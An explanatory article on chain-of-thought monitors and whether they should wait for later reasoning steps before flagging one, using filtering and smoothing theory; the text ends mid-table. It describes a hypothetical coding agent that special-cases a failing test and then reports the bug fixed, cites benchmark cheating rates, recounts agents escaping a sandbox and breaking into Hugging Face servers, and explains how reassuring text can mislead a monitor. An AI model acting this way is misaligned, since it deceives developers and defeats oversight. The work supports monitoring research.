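# Should chain-of-thought monitors judge each reasoning step using what comes after it?

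## What a chain-of-thought monitor reads and when it can act

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers train "reasoning models" to write such text at length. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model or a classifier that reads this text and flags signs of error or misconduct, so that software can block or replace the response, or a person can examine it. Companies use such monitors to watch AI agents, which are models that run code, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf.

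A monitor can judge a reasoning step as soon as it appears, or wait to read what comes next. Models produce many ideas that they later drop, so a monitor that flags every bad idea immediately will raise needless alarms. But an agent may act while the monitor waits.

### One trace with two endings

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. The function comes with twelve tests. The agent writes:

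1. Eleven tests pass. The twelfth asks for the days from 28 February to 1 March 2024. It expects 2 and gets 1.
2. The function takes month lengths from a table in which February always has 28 days.
3. I could make the function return 2 whenever it receives exactly these two dates. Then all twelve tests would pass.

In the honest ending, the agent continues:

4. But every other leap year would still come out wrong, so that repairs nothing.
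5. The lookup should give February 29 days in leap years.
6. (Saves this change to the file and runs the tests. All twelve pass.)
7. (Tells the developer that leap years now work.)

In the cheating ending, it continues:

4. Other functions use the same table, and changing it might break them.
5. So I'll put a check for these two dates at the top of the function.
6. (Saves this change to the file and runs the tests. All twelve pass.)
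7. (Tells the developer that leap years now work.)

Each numbered line is a step, the unit that a monitor judges. In other settings, a step might be a paragraph. The trace is the whole record, from step 1 to the closing message, and a prefix is the part written so far, such as steps 1 to 3. Steps 6 and 7 are outside actions because they change something beyond the trace, namely a file and what the developer believes about it.

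Programmers call the idea in step 3 special-casing. The audit rules in *TestJack* (2026), which examines whether coding benchmarks can be trusted, describe it as "if" statements that check for the exact inputs used in the tests. The rules require the auditor to change such an input slightly and see what happens. Remarks in the agent's transcript count only as supporting evidence of intent, so the accusation must be based on the code itself.

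Real agents do special-case tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rewrote tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software projects, with a single expected test value changed in each task. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks, and OpenAI's models cheated mostly by special-casing.

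### What goes into a monitor and what comes out

A careful reader of the saved file would find the cheat, but the reasoning can reveal it before the agent saves anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out some of its reasoning, because in a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, any sufficiently long series of dependent computations must pass through the written text, which acts as working memory. On easier tasks, models often write down plans that they could have kept out of the text, sometimes in words as plain as "Let's hack". Neither reason guarantees that the text will reveal harmful plans. Harmful reasoning can stay in the model's activations (its internal numerical state), some harmful acts take little reasoning, and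 developers who train a model against its monitor can teach it to hide its plans. The outlook has also worsened since 2025. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) makes a similar forecast for larger models, based on two measures that its researchers call imperfect proxies. Chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore useful as one layer of oversight, though perhaps only temporarily.

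The monitor is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the task, some or all of the agent's output, and a description of what to look for. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) compares monitors that see different parts of the output. In the coding example, a monitor that sees only the chain of thought reads steps 1 to 5, one that sees only actions reads steps 6 and 7 and the test results, and one with full access reads everything. Across the paper's tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions, and full access generally worked best. Some developers let outside users see only a summary of the reasoning, so not everyone can give a monitor full access.

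A monitor can return just a yes or no, but most designs require more. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight monitor models a physics problem with a step-numbered solution. Each monitor had to report whether the solution contained an error, which step went wrong first, and how confident it was. In a separate condition, the monitors saw one step at a time, without the later steps, and gave a verdict on each prefix. A monitor can also be allowed to abstain. The one in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) read a prefix and predicted which of four answers the reasoning model had settled on, and it could return "N/A" if the prefix was too short to tell.

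When the monitor outputs a score, someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags a step. If it gives step 3 a score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, it flags the step at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more innocent text. Researchers often run the monitor on ordinary traffic and choose the threshold at which it flags, say, one trace in a hundred. They then report how much misconduct it catches at that threshold.

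### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 100 traces, of which 20 contain a fault and 80 are clean. It flags 15 of the faulty traces and 8 of the clean ones.

Recall is the share of faulty traces that the monitor flags, here 15/20 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of clean traces that it does not flag, here 72/80 = 0.90. The 8 flags on clean traces are false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, here 0.825. It is more informative than plain accuracy when faults are rare, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right on 80 of these 100 traces but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Guan and colleagues multiply recall by specificity instead, which gives 0.675 here and penalizes a monitor more for doing badly on either.

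A monitor with these rates can still raise far more false alarms than real catches when faults are rare. If 100 of 100,000 traces contain a fault, the same monitor catches 75 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, about 133 for every real catch. Judging step by step can make this worse if one flagged step is enough to flag the whole trace. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, with independent mistakes, will flag about 7% of clean seven-step traces and 63% of clean hundred-step traces.

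Recall depends heavily on the task. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on self-contained programming problems, but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where a change can touch several files. In one missed case, the agent justified its change by citing backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that. Step 4 of the cheating ending is a similar excuse.

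Localisation means naming the step at which the fault first occurs. Yeadon and colleagues, who define the measure this way, count a missed fault as a failure to locate it. If the monitor flags 15 of 20 faulty traces and picks the right step in 9 of them, its exact localisation is therefore 9/20 = 0.45, because the five it misses also count. Under their rule, a fault begins at the earliest step that commits to a false claim. A solver who proposes an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it has made no error, provided that everything said along the way was true. Applied to the coding example, the rule places the fault in the cheating ending at step 5, where the agent adopts the special case, and there is no fault in the honest ending. A flag on step 3 is then a false alarm in the honest ending, while in the cheating ending it catches the right trace but is two steps early.

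People also find it hard to locate errors in reasoning. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In their discussions, the annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

### Two delays and three times

A monitor's verdict on a step can come late for two unrelated reasons. The monitor may be waiting for the agent to write more steps, and the number of later steps it reads before judging is called the lag. Or the agent may have already written the text, but the monitor, or a person it has alerted, has not finished reading it.

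Suppose the agent writes a step every two seconds, so step 3 appears at second 6 and step 5 at second 10, and it saves the file at second 12. A slow monitor with a lag of zero takes five seconds to read the prefix up to step 3 and gives its verdict at second 11. A fast monitor with a lag of two waits for step 5, reads for one second, and gives its verdict at the same time. Both verdicts arrive before the save, but only the fast monitor's is based on text that includes the agent's decision.

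The two delays also have different remedies. A faster monitor or more computing power shortens the reading time, and an operator can freeze the agent until the reading is done. Freezing doesn't help with the lag, because the monitor needs step 4 and a frozen agent can't write it.

Human readers are far slower. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI connected its monitors to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At two seconds a step, an unpaused agent would write 900 more steps in that time. This is one reason to have automated readers check the steps before people do, as in the layered system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

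Whether a verdict can prevent anything depends on the order of three times: when the agent writes the step, when the verdict arrives, and when harm occurs. Write w(k) for the moment at which step k appears, L for the lag, r for the reading time and h for the moment of harm. The verdict on step k arrives at w(k + L) + r, and it can prevent the harm only if

w(k + L) + r < h,

with enough room left over for someone or something to respond. Harm need not coincide with the outside action that leads to it. The special case in the saved file hurts nobody until the developer ships the code and a customer's booking comes out a day short in February 2028. If step 6 had been a bank transfer or a deleted database, the harm would have come with the action.

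In the July incident, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent celebrated in its chain of thought that it had a set of working Hugging Face credentials. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on the company's machines. The security alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation did not come until 19 July. No chain-of-thought monitor was running on those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used its findings to improve the monitor's recall on these same kinds of behaviour.

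For any given step, the question is therefore how many later steps the monitor should read before its verdict triggers an action, such as a block, a pause or a page to an engineer. This number is the lag. The monitor may score the step earlier without acting on the score. A lag of zero is online monitoring, in which the monitor judges a step using only that step and what came before it. Any longer lag makes the judgement retrospective. Estimation theory makes the same distinction for noisy signals, where the first case is called filtering and the second smoothing.

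At step 3 of the coding trace, a monitor with a lag of zero cannot distinguish the two endings at any threshold, because the text up to that point is identical in both. With a lag of one, it also reads the agent's rejection of the idea in the honest ending, or a possibly innocent remark about other functions in the cheating ending. With a lag of two, it reads the agent's decision before the file is changed. With a lag of three, it reads as far as the save, which is too late to stop the change unless the software holds every save for approval.

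In real traces, the point of decision can be harder to locate. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A monitor that stopped reading at the refusal would have cleared the first agent.

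## Estimating a past state with and without later evidence

Long before anyone monitored a language model, engineers had to choose between judging immediately and waiting for more evidence. A radar station tracking an aircraft gets a new position reading every few seconds, and each reading is slightly off. The aircraft's true position is a hidden state, meaning it changes over time and nobody observes it directly. The readings are observations, which depend on the state but also contain noise. For a chain-of-thought monitor, the hidden state could be whether the agent is cheating at a given step, and the observations are the sentences the agent writes.

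Write x_t for the hidden state at step t, y_t for the observation at that step, and y_1..t for all the observations from step 1 to step t. The record ends at step T. Three estimates of x_t differ only in how much of the record they use:

- Filtering gives p(x_t | y_1..t), the probability of each possible state at step t given the observations up to and including step t.
- Fixed-lag smoothing gives p(x_t | y_1..t+L), which also takes in the next L observations.
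- Full smoothing gives p(x_t | y_1..T), which takes in the whole record.

Fixed-lag smoothing with a lag of zero is the same as filtering. Filtering and full smoothing also agree at the last step, because nothing follows it. In the coding example, a monitor that judges the closing message at step 7 has no later text to wait for.

The theory began in the 1940s, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked out how to recover a signal from noise with the smallest average squared error, provided the signal's statistical properties stay the same over time. In *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, Kalman (1960) removed that restriction with a filter that needs only the previous estimate and the newest observation. Rauch, Tung and Striebel published the matching smoother in 1965. It runs Kalman's filter to the end of the record, then works back from the last step and corrects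 each earlier estimate. Särkkä and Svensson (2023) tell this history in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* and derive both methods from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In one of their simulations, a sensor reports the position of a moving car. The raw readings have a typical error of 0.77 units, the filter's estimates 0.43, and the smoother's 0.27.

Two assumptions keep the amount of computation per step constant however long the trace becomes. The first, called the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the present state and chance. The second is that each observation depends only on the state at its own step. Without such assumptions, a monitor would have to weigh every possible history of the trace, and a trace of 100 steps with two possible states at each step has about 10^30 histories.

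### The forward pass

Suppose an agent is either benign or cheating at each step. It starts as cheating with probability 5%. From one step to the next, a benign agent turns to cheating with probability 5%, and a cheating agent keeps cheating with probability 90%. The monitor labels each sentence "suspicious" or "normal". A cheating agent writes a suspicious sentence with probability 60%, and a benign agent does so with probability 10%. This is a hidden Markov model, meaning that the monitor can't observe the agent's state directly and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

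The agent writes a normal sentence and then a suspicious one. The forward pass processes the sentences in order and computes the probability that the agent is cheating at step 2. It alternates between an update, which applies Bayes' rule to a new sentence, and a prediction, which carries the result over to the next step.

1. Update on sentence 1, which is normal. Cheating gets 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020, and benign gets 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Dividing by their sum gives a probability of cheating of 0.020/0.875 = 0.023.
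2. Predict step 2. The agent was already cheating and continues, or was benign and turns: 0.023 × 0.9 + 0.977 × 0.05 = 0.069.
3. Update on sentence 2, which is suspicious. Cheating gets 0.069 × 0.6 = 0.042, and benign gets 0.931 × 0.1 = 0.093. The probability of cheating is 0.042/0.135 = 0.31.

This is the filtered estimate for step 2. The suspicious sentence multiplies the odds of cheating by six, but the odds started so low that the agent is still more likely to be benign.

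### The backward pass

If the agent then writes a third sentence that is also suspicious, that sentence is evidence about step 3. It is also indirect evidence about step 2, because step 3 depends on step 2. The backward pass measures the strength of that evidence by calculating how likely the later text would be under each possible state at step 2.

If the agent is cheating at step 2, it can keep cheating and write a suspicious sentence, or stop cheating and write one anyway. The total chance of a suspicious sentence is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the agent is benign at step 2, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125. The sentence is therefore 0.55/0.125 = 4.4 times as likely if the agent is cheating at step 2. The filtered odds of cheating were 0.31 to 0.69, or 0.448. Multiplying them by 4.4 gives odds of 1.97, so the probability that the agent was cheating at step 2 is 0.66.

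With two more suspicious sentences, the calculation starts from the last one, which is why the pass runs backward. The figures 0.55 and 0.125 now describe how likely sentence 4 is under each state at step 3. One more round of the same sum brings them back to step 2:

- if cheating at step 2: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.298
- if benign at step 2: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0284

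The ratio is 10.5, which raises the probability that the agent was cheating at step 2 to 0.82. Normal sentences lower this probability in the same way.

| What follows sentence 2 | Chance of this text if cheating at step 2 | Chance if benign at step 2 | Ratio | Probability of cheating at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 | 0.31 |
| One suspicious sentence | 0.55 | 0.125 | 4.4 | 0.66 |
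| Two suspicious sentences | 0.298 | 0.0284 | 10.5 | 0.82 |
| One normal sentence | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Two normal sentences | 0.241 | 0.757 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The second suspicious sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.4, compared with 4.4 for the first, because it is further from step 2, with two uncertain transitions in between.

Särkkä and Svensson mostly use another version of the backward pass, which follows Rauch, Tung and Striebel more closely. It compares the forecast for step 3, made before sentence 3 arrived, with the estimate afterwards. In the example, the forecast probability of cheating at step 3 was 0.313, and the suspicious sentence raised it to 0.732. The smoother passes this change back to step 2 in proportion to the chance of each transition:

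0.309 × (0.9 × 0.732/0.313 + 0.1 × 0.268/0.687) = 0.66.

This version gives the same result and also shows when later text does not change the estimate for an earlier step. If sentence 3 leaves the forecast for step 3 unchanged, both fractions equal 1 and the estimate for step 2 stays at 0.31.

### What a monitor learns by rereading

Many monitors are language models that receive the whole prefix again each time the agent adds a step. An ideal monitor of this kind would revise its estimates for all earlier steps every time it read. For a trace with one normal sentence and three suspicious ones, the probabilities of cheating would develop like this:

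| Text read so far | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (normal) | 0.02 | | | |
| Sentences 1–2 (second suspicious) | 0.09 | 0.31 | | |
| Sentences 1–3 (third suspicious) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.73 | |
| Sentences 1–4 (fourth suspicious) | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last number in each row is a filtered estimate, and the numbers to its left are smoothed estimates. A single reading of the prefix yields both. *Discrete-Time Fixed-Lag Smoothing Algorithms* (Moore, 1973) uses the same fact to build smoothers out of Kalman filters. Estimating where something was L steps ago becomes an ordinary filtering problem if the state includes the last L positions as well as the present one. The resulting smoother holds the estimates for every lag from 0 to L at once.

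An operator can therefore use the same monitor to filter or to smooth, and only has to decide how long to wait before acting on step 2. The operator can act on 0.31 now, or wait one sentence and act on either 0.66 or 0.19. Waiting helps only if the operator also asks the monitor to rescore earlier steps. If the monitor scores only the newest step, the operator sees 0.02, 0.31, 0.73 and 0.92, and never learns that step 2 has gone from doubtful to probable.

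This matters for localisation. With a threshold of 0.5, a monitor that scores only the newest step raises its first flag at step 3. Someone who takes that flag as the start of the cheating will probably be one step late. Multiplying the chances along each possible history gives the probability that the cheating first occurred at each step, given all four sentences:

- step 1: 24%
- step 2: 58%
- step 3: 10%
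- step 4: 2%
- no cheating at any step: 6%

These figures require whole histories, because the estimates for single steps do not show which states occurred together. Särkkä and Svensson note that picking the most probable state at each step does not always give the most probable history. The Viterbi algorithm, from 1967, finds that history. It also makes a forward and a backward pass, but at each step it keeps only the best route to each state instead of adding up all the routes.

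### How quickly the gain from waiting runs out

A random walk, a simpler process, shows how much each further step of lag adds. Suppose a number drifts up or down at random at each step, and an instrument then reads it with some error. The drifts and the errors both have variance 1, meaning their average squared size is 1.

It helps to work with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, because the precisions of independent estimates add up. Let P be the variance of the filter's error once it has settled to a constant value. Before the next reading, the drift raises this variance to P + 1. The reading then contributes a precision of 1, so

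1/P = 1/(P + 1) + 1,

which gives P = 0.618 and a precision of 1.618.

At a lag of one, the estimator also has the next reading. That reading equals the present value plus one drift and one reading error, so it measures the present value with an error variance of 2, or a precision of 0.5. This raises the total precision to 2.118 and lowers the error variance to 1/2.118 = 0.472.

At a lag of two, the next two readings together measure the next value with a precision of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or a variance of 0.667. The drift between the present value and the next adds a variance of 1, so these readings measure the present value with a variance of 1.667, or a precision of 0.6. Adding the precision of 1.618 from the readings up to the present gives a total of 2.218, or an error variance of 0.451.

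Later readings contribute a precision of at most 0.618, however many arrive. Waiting for them therefore reduces the error variance by at most 0.171, from 0.618 to 0.447. The first step of delay achieves 0.146 of that reduction, or 85%. Readings after that add little because they all carry information about the present value only through the next value, and even knowing the next value exactly would not reveal how far the number had just moved.

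The answer changes when the process moves slowly. The table compares this random walk with one that has a drift variance of only 0.01 and the same instrument error.

| Lag | Error variance, fast drift | Share of total gain | Error variance, slow drift | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0% | 0.0951 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.472 | 85% | 0.0869 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.451 | 98% | 0.0802 | 33% |
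| 10 | 0.447 | nearly 100% | 0.0561 | 86% |
| No limit | 0.447 | 100% | 0.0499 | 100% |

When the number barely moves, a reading ten steps later still provides a good deal of information about its current value. One such reading adds little, because the filter has already averaged many earlier ones, but the gains from later readings add up. Waiting ten steps in the slow process achieves roughly the same share of the possible gain as waiting one step in the fast process. The possible gain is also larger in the slow process, where full smoothing cuts the error variance by 48%, compared with 28% in the fast one. If the drift had a variance of 100, smoothing would reduce the error variance by only about 1%, because the number would move so far between readings that the next one would reveal almost nothing about its current value.

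Moore derived a general rule for linear processes of this kind. The improvement is practically complete once the lag reaches two or three times the filter's time constant, which is roughly the number of steps the filter takes to shed two thirds of an old error. The time constant is about one step for the fast random walk and ten for the slow one, so a lag of two to three steps is enough for the fast walk and twenty to thirty for the slow one. Moore also found that when the state is a single number, one step of lag reduces the error variance by at most 25%, and no lag reduces it by more than 50%. The reduction can exceed 50% when the state consists of several interacting quantities and the readings are accurate relative to how much the state moves.

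In general, the value of later evidence depends on how soon the process's present state stops affecting what happens later. In the two-state example, an agent that is cheating now has a 90% chance of cheating at the next step, and a benign agent has a 5% chance. The difference is 0.85, and it is multiplied by 0.85 with every further step, falling to 0.20 after ten steps and 0.04 after twenty. If the two chances were equal, the next state would not depend on the present one, and later text would not help to judge step 2. *Sequential Monte Carlo smoothing with application to parameter estimation* justifies fixed-lag smoothing on this ground. Under suitable conditions, two copies of a process that start in different states become alike at a geometric rate, so observations beyond a moderate lag can be left out with little loss of accuracy.

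The right lag is hard to find even when the equations of the process are known. *Particle-based adaptive-lag online marginal smoothing in general state-space models* (2018) describes this problem in particle smoothers, which represent a probability distribution by a large set of weighted guesses. A lag that is too short misses relevant evidence, while one that is too long makes the estimate erratic, because repeated selection among the guesses leaves only a few distinct versions of the distant past. One earlier proposal sets the lag in proportion to the logarithm of the record's length, but the constant depends on how quickly the influence of earlier states fades, which is hard to calculate or even estimate. The 2018 method therefore adapts the lag as it runs.

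### Why later evidence cannot hurt an ideal reader on average

An ideal reader here means one that knows the true probabilities of the process and applies Bayes' rule without mistakes. For such a reader, the law of total variance shows that more evidence never increases the expected uncertainty. Write X for the past state, with 1 for cheating and 0 for benign, and Y for the later text. Given everything read so far,

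Var(X) = E[Var(X | Y)] + Var(E[X | Y]).

The left side is the reader's uncertainty now. The first term on the right is the uncertainty the reader can expect to have after reading Y. The second is the variance of the reader's future estimate, which measures how much that estimate depends on Y. A variance is never negative, so the expected uncertainty after reading Y cannot exceed the present uncertainty. It is smaller whenever some possible continuation would change the estimate.

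In the two-state example, the uncertainty about step 2 after the first two sentences is 0.309 × 0.691 = 0.214. If the third sentence is suspicious (probability 0.256), the estimate rises to 0.66 and the uncertainty to 0.223. If it is normal (probability 0.744), the estimate falls to 0.19 and the uncertainty to 0.152. The average uncertainty after the third sentence is therefore 0.170, about a fifth less than before. A fourth sentence lowers the average to 0.153, so the gains diminish here too.

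Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates also average to the present one: 0.256 × 0.663 + 0.744 × 0.187 = 0.309. An ideal reader can expect its estimate to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If a monitor's suspicion scores for such steps reliably fell on average after one more sentence, the early scores would be too high, and the monitor's operator could correct them without waiting for that sentence.

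The same argument applies to decisions as well as uncertainty. A reader who has the later text can always ignore it and decide as before, so the best decision with the text is on average at least as good as the best decision without it. This assumes that waiting for the text has no downside, which is false if the agent can act in the meantime.

Consider 1,000 traces that begin with a normal sentence followed by a suspicious one. The agent is cheating at step 2 in 309 of them and benign in the other 691. With no lag, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags step 2 in none of these traces, so it misses all 309 cheating agents. With a lag of one, it flags step 2 in the traces where the third sentence is also suspicious. It catches 170 of the cheating agents, misses the other 139, and raises 86 false alarms, which reduces the number of errors from 309 to 225.

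But waiting caused those 86 false alarms. The agent was benign at step 2, and the monitor would have left it alone if a misleading third sentence had not raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.66. In the 139 missed cases, the verdict was wrong either way, but the third sentence made the monitor more confident in its mistake by lowering the estimate to 0.19. Together, these cases mean that the third sentence moves the estimate away from the truth in more than a fifth of the traces. Waiting still improves the estimate on average, because the sentence moves it toward the truth in the rest. The third sentence can also make the monitor less certain. When that sentence is suspicious, the uncertainty rises from 0.214 to 0.223, because 0.66 is closer to an even chance than 0.31.

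Further evidence can also improve the estimate without improving the decision. If the monitor waits for a fourth sentence, a suspicious third followed by a normal fourth gives 0.54, and the reverse order gives 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, both estimates stay on the side where the third sentence had put them, so the fourth sentence changes no verdict and 225 of the 1,000 remain wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the fourth sentence would change some verdicts, because the estimate exceeds 0.8 only if the third and fourth sentences are both suspicious.

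Särkkä and Svensson give a similar comparison for a noisy communication channel that switches between a regime with few errors and one with many. Over a simulated run of 100 steps, always guessing that no error had occurred was wrong 14% of the time. Picking the most probable state was wrong 11% of the time with the filter and 8% with the smoother. Both methods used the equations that had generated the data, which is the condition under which the guarantee holds.

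### Where written reasoning breaks the assumptions

Nobody has such equations for the reasoning of a language model. The probabilities in the two-state example are made up, and the results depend heavily on them. Suppose benign agents write suspicious sentences 30% of the time instead of 10%, perhaps because the task makes them discuss loopholes. The probability of cheating at step 2, after one normal and three suspicious sentences, then falls from 0.82 to 0.32. Engineers can often estimate such numbers from past data, and Särkkä and Svensson devote a chapter to the methods. For a monitor, that would require many traces in which someone has correctly marked when the cheating began, and the numbers could change with every new task or version of the agent. Most monitors don't use explicit probabilities of this kind. A language model that reads a trace and returns 0.6 has not carried out a forward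 and backward pass, and it may give later text the wrong weight or fail to disregard misleading text.

Earlier steps can also influence written reasoning for longer than the two-state model allows. A language model produces each word from all the preceding text, so an agent can note a shortcut at step 3, work normally for 86 steps, and take the shortcut at step 90. In the two-state model, the state at step 3 would by then have less than a millionth of its original influence, and a lag of two or three steps would look ample. One remedy is to enlarge the state. If "has found a shortcut but not used it" is a separate state, the next state can again depend only on the present one. Särkkä and Svensson remark that the Markov assumption is less restrictive than it first appears, and this kind of enlargement is one reason. But the monitor's designer has to know in advance which plans and facts to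 include, and in open-ended work the list has no obvious end.

The same memory makes sentences depend directly on one another, but the two-state model treats each suspicious sentence as independent evidence. If sentence 3 only restates sentence 2, and the agent would have restated it whether benign or cheating, sentence 3 adds no evidence and the estimate for step 2 should stay at 0.31. A monitor that counts sentence 3 as independent evidence raises the estimate to 0.66. Summaries, repeated plans and quoted instructions are common in long traces, so a monitor that reads more of the trace may become more confident without new evidence.

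The last difference is that an agent writes the sentences that the monitor uses as evidence about it, whereas the noise in a radar receiver doesn't depend on what the pilot wants the operator to believe, at least if nobody is jamming it. Suppose an agent that is cheating at step 2 always follows its suspicious sentence with two normal ones, while benign agents write as before. A monitor that uses the old probabilities lowers its estimate from 0.31 to 0.12. An ideal reader who knew of the habit would raise it to 0.37, because cheating agents now always continue this way and benign agents do so only 76% of the time. Training a model against its monitor, the risk that Korbak and colleagues raised, could produce the same habit without deliberate deception, by rewarding reassuring sentences after a suspicious one.

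The guarantee for ideal readers still holds here. If cheating agents learned to write exactly like benign ones after step 2, the later text would be uninformative, and a reader who knew this would keep the estimate at 0.31. The harm comes from interpreting the agents' new behaviour using probabilities that fit their old behaviour. A longer lag increases this harm because the monitor gives weight to more of the text that the agent wrote after the suspicious step.

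## Which reasoning steps change meaning in light of later ones

Smoothing estimates a past state that later events cannot change. In the two-state example, the agent either was or was not cheating at step 2, and the later sentences only helped the monitor find out which. Some verdicts on written reasoning also depend only on facts that are fixed by the time the agent writes the step. Others depend on what happens afterward, so later text can change the correct verdict as well as the monitor's confidence in it.

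### Four questions about one step

In step 3 of the coding trace, the agent notes that it could make the function return 2 for exactly two dates, so that all twelve tests would pass. A monitor could evaluate this step using four questions.

The statement isn't false, because the tests would pass. A claim about code or physics is true or false when the agent writes it. Later text can expose a mistake that the monitor overlooked, but it can't make a true claim false. Promises such as "I'll restore the test afterwards" are an exception, because they become true or false through what the agent does next.

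For a language model, bad intent can simply mean that the model is already working towards a forbidden result. If an agent has decided to cheat by step 3, later text can reveal that intent but not change it. If it hasn't decided by then, the correct verdict on step 3 is "undecided", even if the agent chooses to cheat at step 5. Someone who knows that the agent eventually cheated can easily misread step 3 as showing that it had already decided to.

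Nobody can say at step 3 whether that step contributed to a bad outcome, because the correct verdict depends on the later steps. In the honest ending there is no bad outcome, while in the cheating ending step 3 supplied the plan.

Some questions about a reasoning step concern the agent's state at the time, such as whether it was stuck or mistaken about which folder it was working in. Filtering and smoothing are methods for answering such questions, and later text changes only the monitor's confidence in the answer.

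A monitor's report that a task is going badly can be correct even if the agent then fails honestly. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how strongly a model's activations indicate that a task is going badly. They built the measure from stories about everyday tasks, with no cheating in them, and applied it to Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Over the ten turns before a cheat, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points, yet 73% of those runs at some point reached the level at which the others cheated. A monitor that reported trouble in those runs would have been wrong only if it had also reported an intent to cheat. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal did not separate runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

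Contribution has two meanings, and later text affects them differently. One concerns what happened in a particular run. *CORRECT* (2025), which studies failures in teams of agents, writes R = 1 for a successful run and R = 0 for a failed one. Step k is a decisive error if

R(run) = 0 and R(run with step k corrected) = 1.

If several steps qualify as decisive, the earliest counts. Since the definition covers only failed runs, a step that is decisive in one run may not be an error in another that succeeds. *TrajAudit* (2026) tests this idea on coding agents. Annotators correct the suspected step, leave everything before it unchanged, and restart the agent from there.

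The other meaning of a step is its effect on what was likely to happen. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a prefix as the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from there. They estimate it from 128 continuations. If 64 succeed when started just before a step and 16 succeed when started just after it, the step has cut the chance of success from 50% to 12.5%, whatever happened later in the original trace. Even a correct solution can contain a step that made failure more likely. On hard competition problems, potential dropped sharply at some point in 18% of the correct solutions by Qwen3-32B and 41% of those by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

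### A false equation that the agent later corrects

Under the annotation rules of Yeadon and colleagues, a step is an error if it makes a false claim. The earliest false claim counts even if the solver repairs it, never uses it, or makes a more damaging mistake later. Missing derivations and plausible but unsupported claims don't count. The same rule applies to approaches the solver abandons. Applying conservation of energy correctly and then dropping the approach is not an error, but applying it incorrectly is, even if the abandoned work affects nothing else.

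Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first error in a solution rather than the one that mattered most. In an example they gave annotators, step 2 has a body falling from height 2R when the problem gives R, and the solver uses 2R consistently from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer, but annotators should still mark step 2. The researchers chose this rule so that annotators would not also have to judge which mistake mattered most, a judgement they considered less reliable.

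In one of their traces, on a problem about quantum channels, the solver wrongly wrote that the Choi rank was one. Several steps later it calculated the rank as d, the dimension of the system, and went on to the right answer. Under the rules this trace contains an error, though a harmless one. Such errors are common in their data. Of the 24 solutions that combined a right answer with an error, eight had errors that the solver repaired or made in an exploratory branch, seven had false side remarks, and seven had slips that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, likewise treat a step's validity and its usefulness for reaching the right answer as independent criteria.

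Other researchers would label the same kind of trace differently. Suppose a model has to work out 7 × 8 + 6 and writes:

1. 7 × 8 = 54.
2. Adding 6 gives 60.
3. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56.
4. So the answer is 62.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels every step, marking it wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and right if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error. The paper contrasts this with outcome-based labelling, which counts a step as right if the model can reach the correct answer by continuing from it. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses an annotation prompt to check whether a later step contradicts the current one without the model ever acknowledging it, and counts explicit corrections separately.

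| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest false claim | First error | – | – | – |
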